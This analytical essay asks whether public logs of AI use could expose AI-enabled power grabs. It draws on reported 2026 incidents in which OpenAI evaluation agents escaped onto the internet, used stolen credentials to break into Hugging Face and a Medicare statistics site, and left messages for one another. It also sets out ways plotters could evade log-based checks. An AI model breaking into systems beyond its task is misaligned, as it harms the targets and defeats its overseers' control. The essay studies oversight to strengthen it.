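Even if they did, the check would flag every use on the judge's list. A lawful tax inquiry and the preparation of blackmail material would look equally unfamiliar to the judge, who had requested neither. The operators of jabber.ru faced part of this problem, since they knew they had not ordered the false certificates but did not know whether a court had approved the wiretap.

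CT avoids the problem because the domain owner can say with authority that a certificate is wrong. Some of the tests for assigning blame in Treitz's formal model start from a certificate that an outside party has already found to be incorrect. In a power grab, the authoriser would say that the entry was correct, and the victim would have no authority to overrule them.

If an AI system enters a target's computers, those computers may record what it did there. These records can't show who approved the use, but they can reveal that something is wrong, even without a log.

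### Hugging Face: the target noticed first

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems while trying to complete a test. These were not power grabs, and no person had ordered the break-ins. But the developer and the target had separate records of the same events, so the incidents show what such records can and cannot reveal.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first target to notice. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its network. The company's security software had used a language model to separate suspicious signals from ordinary activity, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes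 a later count from the company of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done and which credentials it had taken, but it did not know whose model it was. It also did not know whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial service's safeguards or used a model that anyone could download.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence and did not recognise it. Its agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. They escaped onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help with the test. They used login credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

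OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk by the company. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

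OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records on 20 July and found that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. That investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Willison points out that OpenAI learned of its agents' role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

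The stolen credentials served the same purpose as the public key in Cloudflare's system, because both organisations had recorded them independently. A public log could have helped the organisations find each other sooner if it had included something both could look up, such as the outside servers that each run contacted. The fields in the specimen entry would probably not have been enough, because they would have shown an unreleased model with safeguards off taking an approved cybersecurity test, which would have matched OpenAI's authorisation record.

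The check misses this because OpenAI had authorised the test but not the break-in. A single run of an AI agent can include thousands of actions that nobody chose individually. If the log has one entry per run, an approved run can include an action that every approver would have refused.

OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the damaged Artifactory system offline, but the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals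 could have led to a faster response.

These people had far more information than a public log would give. They could connect the activity to a particular test and look at what the agents had done, but they still misjudged how serious it was. The activity may have seemed less alarming because it came from an approved test. A second approver reading an AI-use log could make a similar mistake.

### Medicare: the target did not notice

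The other incident happened earlier but became known later. An agency called Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics site early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

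The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says this included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Services Australia did not notice the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found it during a review of past agent activity that began after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

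Almost a month later, OpenAI notified the target, Services Australia. It sent the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, through an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributes the gap between its discovery and the email to "validating and investigating the facts".

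The two targets had very different chances of noticing the intrusions. The agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions, seized administrator credentials and moved between several groups of servers, and Hugging Face had software that checked for unusual combinations of events. The Medicare agent broke into a single, outdated statistics site. A target's records are therefore most useful when an intrusion is large and the target has good monitoring.

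In both cases, the first people to recognise the break-in used detailed records of what the agents had done. Hugging Face had logs of activity on its own systems, and OpenAI had records of past runs. Neither discovery depended on comparing an account or approval number with a private authorisation record.

Much of a power grab would leave the target even less to find. A hacked advice system, as in the military coup scenario, might contain traces of the attack, but an official could use a model to draft emergency decrees or list judges to remove without touching the judges' computers. The judges would have no evidence until the official acted on the plan.

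### Telling targets about uses that concern them

One remedy is to tell the targets, either by naming in the log the people or institutions that each use concerned or by having the provider notify them privately. If the judges on the removal list learned that the president's office had spent an afternoon using the model on matters concerning them, under the heading "continuity planning", they would have good reason to ask questions. They still could not prove that the use was illegitimate, because they would have no authorisation record and might not know what the model had written.

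Someone would have to identify the targets. A plotter would leave the target field blank, so the provider would need software that read the prompts and outputs and extracted names. This is easier when an agent contacts an outside system, because software can record the address. Notices based on those addresses might have warned Services Australia, but they would also have produced false alarms. Albanese mentioned three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents might have contacted. His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agents had accessed only public information there and that the interactions appeared entirely normal. But Information Age reports that at one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data, so a notice would have given the institute something real to investigate. The other two organisations would apparently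 have investigated ordinary visits.

Naming people in the public log would also harm many who had nothing to do with a plot. A government might use AI to check a benefit claim, prepare a medical case or investigate a complaint, and an entry naming the person concerned could expose private facts or make them look like a suspect. Hashing the names would offer little protection, since anyone could hash the name of every judge in the country and look for matches.

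Private notices would avoid most of this exposure. Hicks describes systems that remove sensitive details before information enters a log, or before a particular reader sees it. A target could then see more than the general public. But an organisation can also invoke privacy to resist scrutiny. Hicks gives the example of Uber, which did this to impede a challenge by drivers who wanted information about the system that governed their work.

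Notices create a different problem for lawful investigations, because a suspect who receives one can destroy evidence or warn others. US federal wiretap law therefore delays the notice. A judge must ensure that the people named in a wiretap order receive notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends. They learn the date of the order, the period it covered and whether investigators intercepted any communications. The judge can also notify other people whose conversations investigators intercepted, and can postpone a notice for good cause.

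A similar rule for AI might help against a slow power grab. The executive coup scenario unfolds in stages, so notices that arrived after 90 days could still warn some of the head of state's opponents in time. The notices would be useless in the military coup scenario, because the officers could occupy the government buildings before anyone received one. A head of state with influence over the courts might also persuade a judge to keep postponing the notices.

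Cryptography can reduce how much investigators must reveal in the meantime. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for holding court-ordered surveillance accountable. It builds on a US judge's idea of publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each sealed case. Judges, law-enforcement agencies and technology companies also post cryptographic commitments to a public ledger. A commitment keeps a document hidden from outsiders but prevents its author from later swapping it for another.

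The participants then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a company could prove that the data it handed over matched a judge's order while keeping both secret. The participants can also calculate joint statistics, such as the number of orders, without showing one another their records.

For an AI-use log, this would let outsiders confirm that every use in L had a matching record in A without reading either. It could expose a use that was never approved or that exceeded its approval, without revealing suspects' names to the public. The commitments would also preserve evidence in case a court or legislature later ordered the participants to open them. But the proofs show only that the records agree. If a judge approved a search of opposition politicians' messages on a false pretext, and the police carried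 it out as ordered, every proof would still be valid.

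## Who would look at the log without such a record?

When the right people approve a use for an improper purpose, every authorisation record matches the log. Someone who keeps no such record, but has other grounds for suspicion, then has to raise the alarm. Several groups have a reason to look: the AI company's staff, the company itself when a government is the customer, legislators and auditors, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, rivals, and journalists and campaign groups. The table gives a rough judgement of each. Everyone can read the public log, so the access column lists only what else each group can see.

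| Watcher | Access beyond the log | Competence | Motive | Protection from reprisal | Who would receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Internal projects and some records | High | Mixed, since their jobs depend on the company | Weak if the suspect is senior | Managers, the board, sometimes a regulator |
| Company supplying a government | Contract terms and broad kinds of use | High on the model, low on the operation | Mixed, since the government is a customer | The courts, slowly | No obvious body |
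| Legislators and auditors | Documents and interviews, but less for classified work | Strong on procedure, weaker on AI | Strongest in opposition | Good while the legislature can act | The legislature |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | High | Professional reputation | Depends on their contract | Depends on their contract |
| Rivals and political factions | Their own contacts | Varies | Strong but partisan | Weak for firms that sell to the same government | Regulators, legislators, the press |
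| Journalists and campaign groups | Sources and freedom-of-information requests | Varies | Strong for a few | Depends on the country's press law | The public |

### Staff of the AI company

Employees know the company's projects, so they could question an entry that an outsider would overlook. Suppose the log showed that an executive's account had used 2 billion tokens on an unreleased model with safeguards off. An engineer who knew of no project that would explain this, and who knew how little computing office work needs, would have reason to ask about it.

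Restricting access to a model leaves fewer employees who could recognise a strange use of it. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to a company's most advanced internal systems, based on need and possibly on security clearance, which would keep dangerous models away from most staff. They propose that each company set up a team and a board to supervise internal deployment and enforce its rules through technical monitoring and human review. They would also have companies share information about a system's capabilities, tests and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, but this would not tell an agency how the chief executive had used the system.

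Knowing the company does not guarantee good judgement. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and let the tests continue. They were also dealing with a software fault, not with a superior who might dismiss them for asking questions.

An employee who suspects a senior executive needs somewhere outside the company to report the suspicion. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report. An executive's use of a model to plan a smear campaign probably wouldn't trigger one either.

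Forethought wants national security whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress. It also suggests that AI researchers form a coalition and individually pledge to boycott certain uses of their work. It reasons that the researchers' high salaries are a sign of bargaining power, so employers and governments would have to take them seriously. The pledges might deter an executive who still needed those researchers, but would be less likely to deter one whose models could do their jobs.

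### What Anthropic knew about the Maduro raid

A company that supplies a government may have to ask others how the government used its model. In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources saying that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, both to prepare for the operation and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

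Anthropic had almost no means of directly observing how the Pentagon used its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, which neither side disputed. The Pentagon uses a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic's usage policy binds the Pentagon only by contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it. In a separate appeal, the company told the court that it also has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

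Forethought says government contracts often require zero data retention. Under that requirement, if an employee later saw a suspicious government entry in an AI-use log, the company would also have no stored prompts to compare with it.

The company does know the broad kinds of work involved. In a public statement, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. To learn about one particular raid, it apparently had to ask Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts whose products include Claude. Accounts of that conversation differ:

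- SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a Wall Street Journal report that an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used Claude.
- A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) described it as one executive asking another whether the raid had involved Claude at all.
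- Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, places the exchange at a regular meeting between the companies. A Palantir executive took it as a sign of disapproval and, according to a senior defence official, reported it to the Pentagon.
- An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that this account was false, and said the company had discussed the matter with partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

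The denial does not rule out a question at a routine meeting, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described its inquiry as routine. Most likely, someone at Anthropic did ask, and the dispute is about how the question sounded. Several of the accounts come from officials who were in conflict with the company at the time. It is unclear what prompted the question or whether Palantir answered it. Anthropic declined to say publicly whether the military had used Claude in any specific operation.

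A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Given what the court found, Anthropic must have based that confidence mainly on what customers and partners told it.

Anthropic could have answered part of its question from a complete AI-use log. An entry for the night of the raid would have shown that the military was running Claude, and how heavily, but not whether officers were using it to summarise weather reports or to choose whom to shoot.

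### What happened after Anthropic asked

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, said on a podcast that the inquiry had alarmed him. Fortune reports that he feared the software might refuse to work during a later raid and put troops at risk, and that he raised this with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Albergotti's sources said the exchange with Palantir led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

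In the formal dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The question about the raid was therefore at most one cause of the penalty.

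Courts gave Anthropic partial protection. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found the exclusion reasonable partly because Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The government did not have to show that the company meant harm. Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

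Another supplier that noticed a suspicious entry would have to weigh this outcome. If it objected that an operation broke its terms, the customer could cite the objection as a reason to exclude it. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. That wording might not protect a company that accepted the terms and later reported a breach.

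### Legislators and audit offices

Legislators have a public mandate to demand documents and question officials, and opposition members have a strong motive to do so. But Forethought thinks legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military, intelligence and police use of AI, much of which is secret. It proposes giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security.

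The GAO did such an audit at a civilian agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), after two members of the House of Representatives asked it to examine the tax agency's use of AI. Federal agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses and publish part of it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The public could not expect to see 65 of them, because the agency considered them too sensitive or they were exempt research projects.

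The full internal inventory also had gaps. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Some entries appeared late. For example, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats among its computer users, but did not list it until June 2025. The inventory omitted several AI tools that, according to officials, the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases.

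A complete log would contain the tools missing from the inventory, but the audit still shows what recognizing illegitimate entries can require. Nobody could have found those tools by reading the inventory more carefully. The GAO's staff had to read other documents, look for uses that should have been listed, and interview the officials responsible. They would need the same powers to find out what "continuity planning" meant in a log entry.

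The GAO took almost two years, from April 2024 to March 2026, to produce its report. In the executive coup scenario, the head of state might have dissolved the legislature that requested such a report before it was finished. The IRS also cooperated and accepted all eight recommendations, which a plotter would have no reason to do.

Secrecy rules can keep even a well-designed register from the public. The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems but places entries for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. The database lists systems rather than individual uses, so an official with access could confirm that a police force had registered a tool but not what the force did with it on a given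 day.

If the Pentagon keeps Claude Gov's risk scores, an auditor with clearance could start by asking for the highest-scoring prompts and comparing their times with those in the log. But the scores probably measure danger in general, so a polite request to draft an emergency decree might score low.

### Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works within an AI company and examines its systems closely. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. It is unclear how far either company had carried out its pledge by late November. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues treated embedded evaluation as an arrangement still under discussion, but this is weak evidence of delay because they were writing about how much access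 auditors need in general.

Goyal and colleagues describe what they call the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let three researchers work at its offices for six days and examine only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Evaluators with this kind of access could learn far more than a reader of the log, but they would depend on the company they were investigating. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many independent auditors have little. Their experiments suggest that the value of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's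 internal workings it could see.

More queries and larger auditors helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But seeing inside the model was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. The models tested were mostly small and artificial, and neither task resembles judging a political plot. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on records that the suspect selects.

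Evaluators would be best placed to notice a developer's own executives misusing an unreleased model. Their contract would have to let them examine the executives' use as well as the model, and it would have to name someone outside the company to receive their findings. They would help much less with a government user, because if Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, an evaluator in Anthropic's offices cannot either.

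### Rivals, journalists and campaign groups

A rival AI company could understand an entry's technical details and might enjoy exposing a competitor, but it might also want the competitor's contract. When Anthropic's representatives met Hegseth in February, he told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to give military users models without many of the ordinary safeguards, according to Axios. A supplier in that position has little reason to accuse the customer. Similarly, when a partner asked an awkward question, Palantir reportedly told the Pentagon.

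Political factions have a stronger motive, because a power grab would be aimed at them. An opposition party would read every entry from the Office of the President and ask about "continuity planning" in parliament. It would probably also question an entry about a real flood plan, and the president's supporters would dismiss both complaints as partisan. Factions may therefore be good at drawing attention to entries but struggle to persuade anyone else that an entry is illegitimate.

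Journalists reported that Claude was used in the Maduro raid. They relied on people who knew about it rather than on a published record, and even those sources did not establish what the model had done. With a log, a reporter could have asked better questions, such as why usage rose on a particular night. Reporters have worked from logs before, such as those kept by police.

Forethought suggests a permanent organisation to track government AI through open sources. It would monitor executive orders, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to reclassify documents. It could notice, for example, that an unusual log entry came two days before an emergency declaration. Obtaining the government's own usage logs would take more skill. Hicks observes that people have to develop specific expertise to use freedom-of-information laws, and that the important part of a large data release can be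 hard to find.

### Why automation removes witnesses

A plot that needs many people also creates many witnesses. An officer ordered to clear a parliament building knows what the order is for, whatever the stated reason, and can refuse, delay or tell someone. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders refused orders. They could recognise the problem without a log because they were the ones being asked to act.

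If AI systems do the work instead, fewer people receive such orders. Forethought adds that a large bureaucracy slows leaders down, and that AI could remove this delay along with the people. The specimen entry's 40,000 requests might replace weeks of work by lawyers, analysts and clerks, any of whom could have wondered why the president needed a list of judges. That would leave one official and two approvers, so a journalist would also have fewer people to call.

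Forethought also sees an advantage in automation, because AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people. They reason in writing and automatically create records, which other AI systems could search for suspicious behaviour. But a log limited to metadata would omit these records, because they are part of the contents. Unless someone reviews the contents confidentially, automation removes the human witness and the public can see only the time, the account and the token count.

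The model could also refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants AI systems in government to refuse to help overthrow a civilian government, and discusses training them to follow the law as well as their instructions. Such a refusal could stop some plots even if nobody read the log. But the possibility of refusal alarmed Michael, and the Washington appeals court accepted it as a reasonable ground for excluding a supplier. A commander would ask for a model that never refuses whether they feared losing soldiers or were planning a coup.

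### Publication without a duty to read

Critics of disclosure doubt that publishing records achieves much when nobody has to read them. According to Hicks, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni finds little evidence that transparency effectively holds institutions accountable. Etzioni thinks transparency can support regulation but not replace it, because citizens lack the time and resources to demand and analyse data.

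Hicks cites research by Ferry and Eckersley, who found that accountability weakened when the UK replaced formal audits of English local authorities with a requirement to publish datasets, which came with little context. An AI-use log could weaken accountability in the same way if a government used it to justify cutting inspections. But Ferry and Eckersley also found that in countries without effective regulation, publication can help people get around corrupt official audits. A log is likewise most useful when someone plotting a power grab controls the inspectors.

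Defenders of a public log can reply that it does not need many readers. One Hacker News post was enough to start the response to the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, and everyone who followed it could look at the same entries. If *n* people read an entry independently and each has a probability *p* of recognising that it is bad, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 300 readers each have only a 1% chance of noticing an illegitimate entry, the chance that at least one notices is about 95%. This argument works well for unauthorised uses and procedural breaches, where some readers may know a relevant fact or rule. It is much weaker for an improper purpose. If nothing in the entry distinguishes a decree from a flood plan, each reader's chance of noticing, *p*, is close to zero and extra readers add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that readers are independent,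 but the same two words mislead all of them.

### Nobody owns an AI-use entry

Even if a few capable readers would be enough, each has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. Economists call this the free-rider problem, in which people tend to contribute too little to something they would benefit from anyway. CT largely avoids it because each domain owner watches for one name and gets most of the benefit of that effort.

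An AI-use log would be different because a reader could have little personal incentive to investigate an entry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigating an entry costs a reader $50 of time and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping a power grab that would cost a country of 300 million people $100 billion. The expected benefit to the country is $1 million, so someone should investigate, but the reader's own share of that benefit is about a third of a cent.

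Some people would read the log anyway, out of curiosity, conviction or professional ambition. Strangers did find the 1.1.1.1 certificates, but that address is famous, unlike account 0417. Volunteers would probably focus on famous politicians and recent scandals, and leave unread the entries of a ministry that is rarely in the news.

A legislature could make someone responsible for reviewing the log by funding an office to examine every entry that records model use with safeguards off and publish its reasons for clearing each one. The office's staff would have a duty to read those entries and careers that depended on doing it well. But a plotter would also know which office to weaken by cutting its budget or replacing its director.

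## What can metadata show about legitimacy?

Metadata can show that a use broke a rule if the rule is public and concerns something the log records. It rarely shows what the use was for. A government planning for floods and a government planning to stay in power after losing an election could produce identical entries. Patterns across many entries reveal more than single entries do, but they mostly show what someone was working on rather than why. Recording more detail would make the patterns clearer, but it would also expose more about innocent people.

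### Four rules for the specimen entry

A rule check tests an entry's fields against a fixed condition, much as a bank's software blocks withdrawals above a daily limit. The table applies four invented rules to the specimen entry, in which account 0417 at the Office of the President used 2 billion tokens on an unreleased model with safeguards off.

| Invented rule | What the entry shows | What else a reader needs | Result |
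|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model with safeguards off requires two approvals, each listed separately | One approval, AR-2291 | Nothing | Breach |
| Only accounts on a public list may switch safeguards off | Account 0417, safeguards off | The list | Breach if 0417 is not on it |
| Only staff who test models may use unreleased ones | Account 0417, model 7.2 | The account holder's role | Undecided |
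| No account may use more than 500 million tokens a day | 2 billion tokens | Nothing | Breach, at four times the limit |

Anyone could run these checks with simple software and get the same answers. If the office disputed a result, both sides could check the same field against the same rule. The rule on unreleased models can't be checked here because the entry does not give the account holder's role. A public log could fix this by listing a job title without a name.

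Users can sometimes follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. The official could split the 2 billion tokens across four accounts and stay exactly at the limit on each. Ansari's list of threats to controls on AI use includes a similar trick, in which one user sends requests through many fake identities. A limit on the whole office's use would catch the four accounts.

Readers can check other rules only by counting across many entries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that militaries should develop their AI systems using models from several independent AI projects. They also want strong general-purpose abilities, such as strategic planning, shared widely, including with the legislature. A reader could look in the log for breaches of both, such as a year of defence ministry entries that all name one developer's models, or daily use of model 7.2 by the president's office and none from any legislator's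 account.

Metadata can show who has access to powerful AI without showing what anyone did with it. This may be the most useful thing it can reveal about a power grab, since Davidson and colleagues consider exclusive access a danger in itself.

Some of their other rules, such as the rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, cannot be checked this way because no field records whose interests a use served. Legislators could partly fill this gap with a broader rule on access, such as a ban on political offices using models with safeguards off. A plotter who needed such a model would then have to break the rule in a way that anyone could spot. But the ban would also stop lawful work, and Davidson and colleagues warn that overly cautious rules are burdensome, which makes them easier for someone seeking power to remove. The ban also would not affect a plot that needed only ordinary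 drafting and legal research.

### Identical metadata, different purposes

Two offices could have identical entries, both like the specimen but with every approval in order, while one writes a flood plan and the other writes the emergency decrees. A test that uses only the metadata must flag both offices or neither, or flag them equally often if it involves chance. A more capable AI system would do no better, because the entries don't differ.

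Real entries will usually differ a little. The decrees might need longer prompts, or the plotters might prefer to work at night. A quantity called the total variation distance sets a limit on how much these differences can help. Let P(x) be the share of legitimate uses that have metadata x, and Q(x) the share of illegitimate uses that have the same metadata. The distance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

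TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is the smallest share of illegitimate uses whose metadata would have to change for the two groups to look the same overall. It is 0 if the groups already match and 1 if they have no metadata in common.

A test's true-positive rate is the share of illegitimate uses it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses it flags. For every possible test,

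true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

Flagging all uses with metadata x adds Q(x) to the true-positive rate and P(x) to the false-positive rate. The difference between the rates is therefore largest when the test flags exactly the metadata that is more common among illegitimate uses. That largest difference is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the flagged metadata, which equals the total variation distance. The formula includes a half because P and Q each add up to 100%, so Q exceeds P on some metadata by the same total amount that it falls short on the rest, and the full sum counts both amounts.

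The next table gives an example with invented figures, using the number of tokens as the only metadata.

| Tokens in the entry | Legitimate uses | Careless plotters | Plotters imitating ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 million | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 1 billion | 5% | 50% | 10% |

For the careless plotters, the distance is 0.5. The best test by this measure flags every entry of 10 million tokens or more, which catches 80% of illegitimate uses and flags 30% of legitimate ones. Once the plotters break up most of their large jobs, the distance falls to 0.1, and the same test catches 40% of illegitimate uses and still flags 30% of legitimate ones. If their entries matched the legitimate column exactly, the distance would be zero, and a flagged entry would be no more suspicious than one picked at random.

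Plotters could imitate other fields too, by working office hours and copying the stated purposes that emergency planners use. A head of state could also make ordinary use look more like the plot by ordering his staff to do their routine work on model 7.2 with safeguards off. The specimen entry would then no longer stand out.

But imitating ordinary entries takes time. If these contain about 10 million tokens each, a plotter who needs 2 billion must spread the work over 200 entries. A head of state who is weakening institutions over several years can do this, but officers who want to act next week may not be able to. The distance between plotters' entries and lawful ones will therefore stay above zero when a plot needs speed or computing power that lawful users seldom need.

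Even a small distance can be useful. If one plot in ten involves something that no lawful user does, the distance is at least 0.1, and a test for that sign would catch a tenth of plots with no false alarms. The bound applies only to the fields in the log, so adding a reviewer's verdict on the contents could increase the distance.

### Twenty illegitimate entries in a million

Even a test that separates the two groups well will produce mostly false alarms if illegitimate uses are rare. Suppose a log has 1,000,000 entries, of which 20 are illegitimate, and a test catches 90% of the illegitimate entries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the test is better than anyone could promise. It would produce:

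- 20 × 90% = 18 true alerts
- 999,980 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Only 18 of about 10,018 alerts are true, or 0.18%. If each alert took one working day to investigate, investigating them all would take about 45 people a year.

For half of the alerts to be true, the test could produce only 18 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0018% (18 ÷ 999,980), or one in roughly 55,600 legitimate entries. Reviewers would struggle even to measure a rate that low, because they would need hundreds of thousands of entries they already knew to be legitimate.

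Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, make the same argument about mass surveillance. They calculate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million. They also doubt that anyone could build a system that accurate, because terrorist attacks are rare and differ in motive, planning and execution. A program trained on a few dissimilar cases can learn coincidental patterns, such as a link between terrorism and shoe size, and then fail on new data. Car theft is easier to predict because police have many similar cases to learn from.

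The designers of a test for AI-enabled power grabs would have even fewer cases to learn from. They could train the test on invented plots, but the 90% detection rate would then measure how well it recognised their own ideas of a plot.

The alerts in the example are about 90 times as likely to be illegitimate as entries picked at random, so they could be a good starting point for a second check. Suppose this check also catches 90% of illegitimate entries and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. About 16 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so 14% would be true. The second check would need new information, such as an interview or a project file. A second program reading the same metadata would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and the two together could not exceed the bound.

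Another option is to log only privileged access. If only 10,000 entries involved models with safeguards off, and all 20 illegitimate uses were among them, the original test would give 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 15% of alerts would be true without a second check. This works only if plotters need privileged access, because a plotter who used an ordinary model would leave no entry.

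Too many false alarms can also weaken the test over time, because reviewers add exceptions for whatever keeps triggering it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper about security teams' rules for detecting attacks, reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist. For example, if flood plans kept causing false alarms, a reviewer might exempt "continuity planning" and never remove the exemption.

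### Grouping entries by user

Reviewers could judge users instead of entries. Suppose the million entries come from 10,000 users with 100 entries each, and two of those users are plotters who made ten illegitimate entries each. One user in 5,000 is then a plotter, and one entry in 50,000 is illegitimate. Even before any test, a random user is therefore ten times as likely to be a plotter as a random entry is to be illegitimate.

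The benefit depends on how reviewers combine the alerts. The table uses the same test as before, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate per entry.

| What reviewers flag | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each suspicious entry | 10,000 entries | 18 entries | 0.18% |
| Users with at least one suspicious entry | 6,340 users | 2 users | 0.03% |
| Users with seven or more, if false alarms are random | 0.7 users on average | 2 users | 74% |
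| Users with seven or more, if 100 users cause all the false alarms | 100 users | 2 users | 2% |

Flagging everyone with at least one suspicious entry is a poor method. If each legitimate entry has an independent 1% chance of being marked suspicious, an innocent user with 100 entries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

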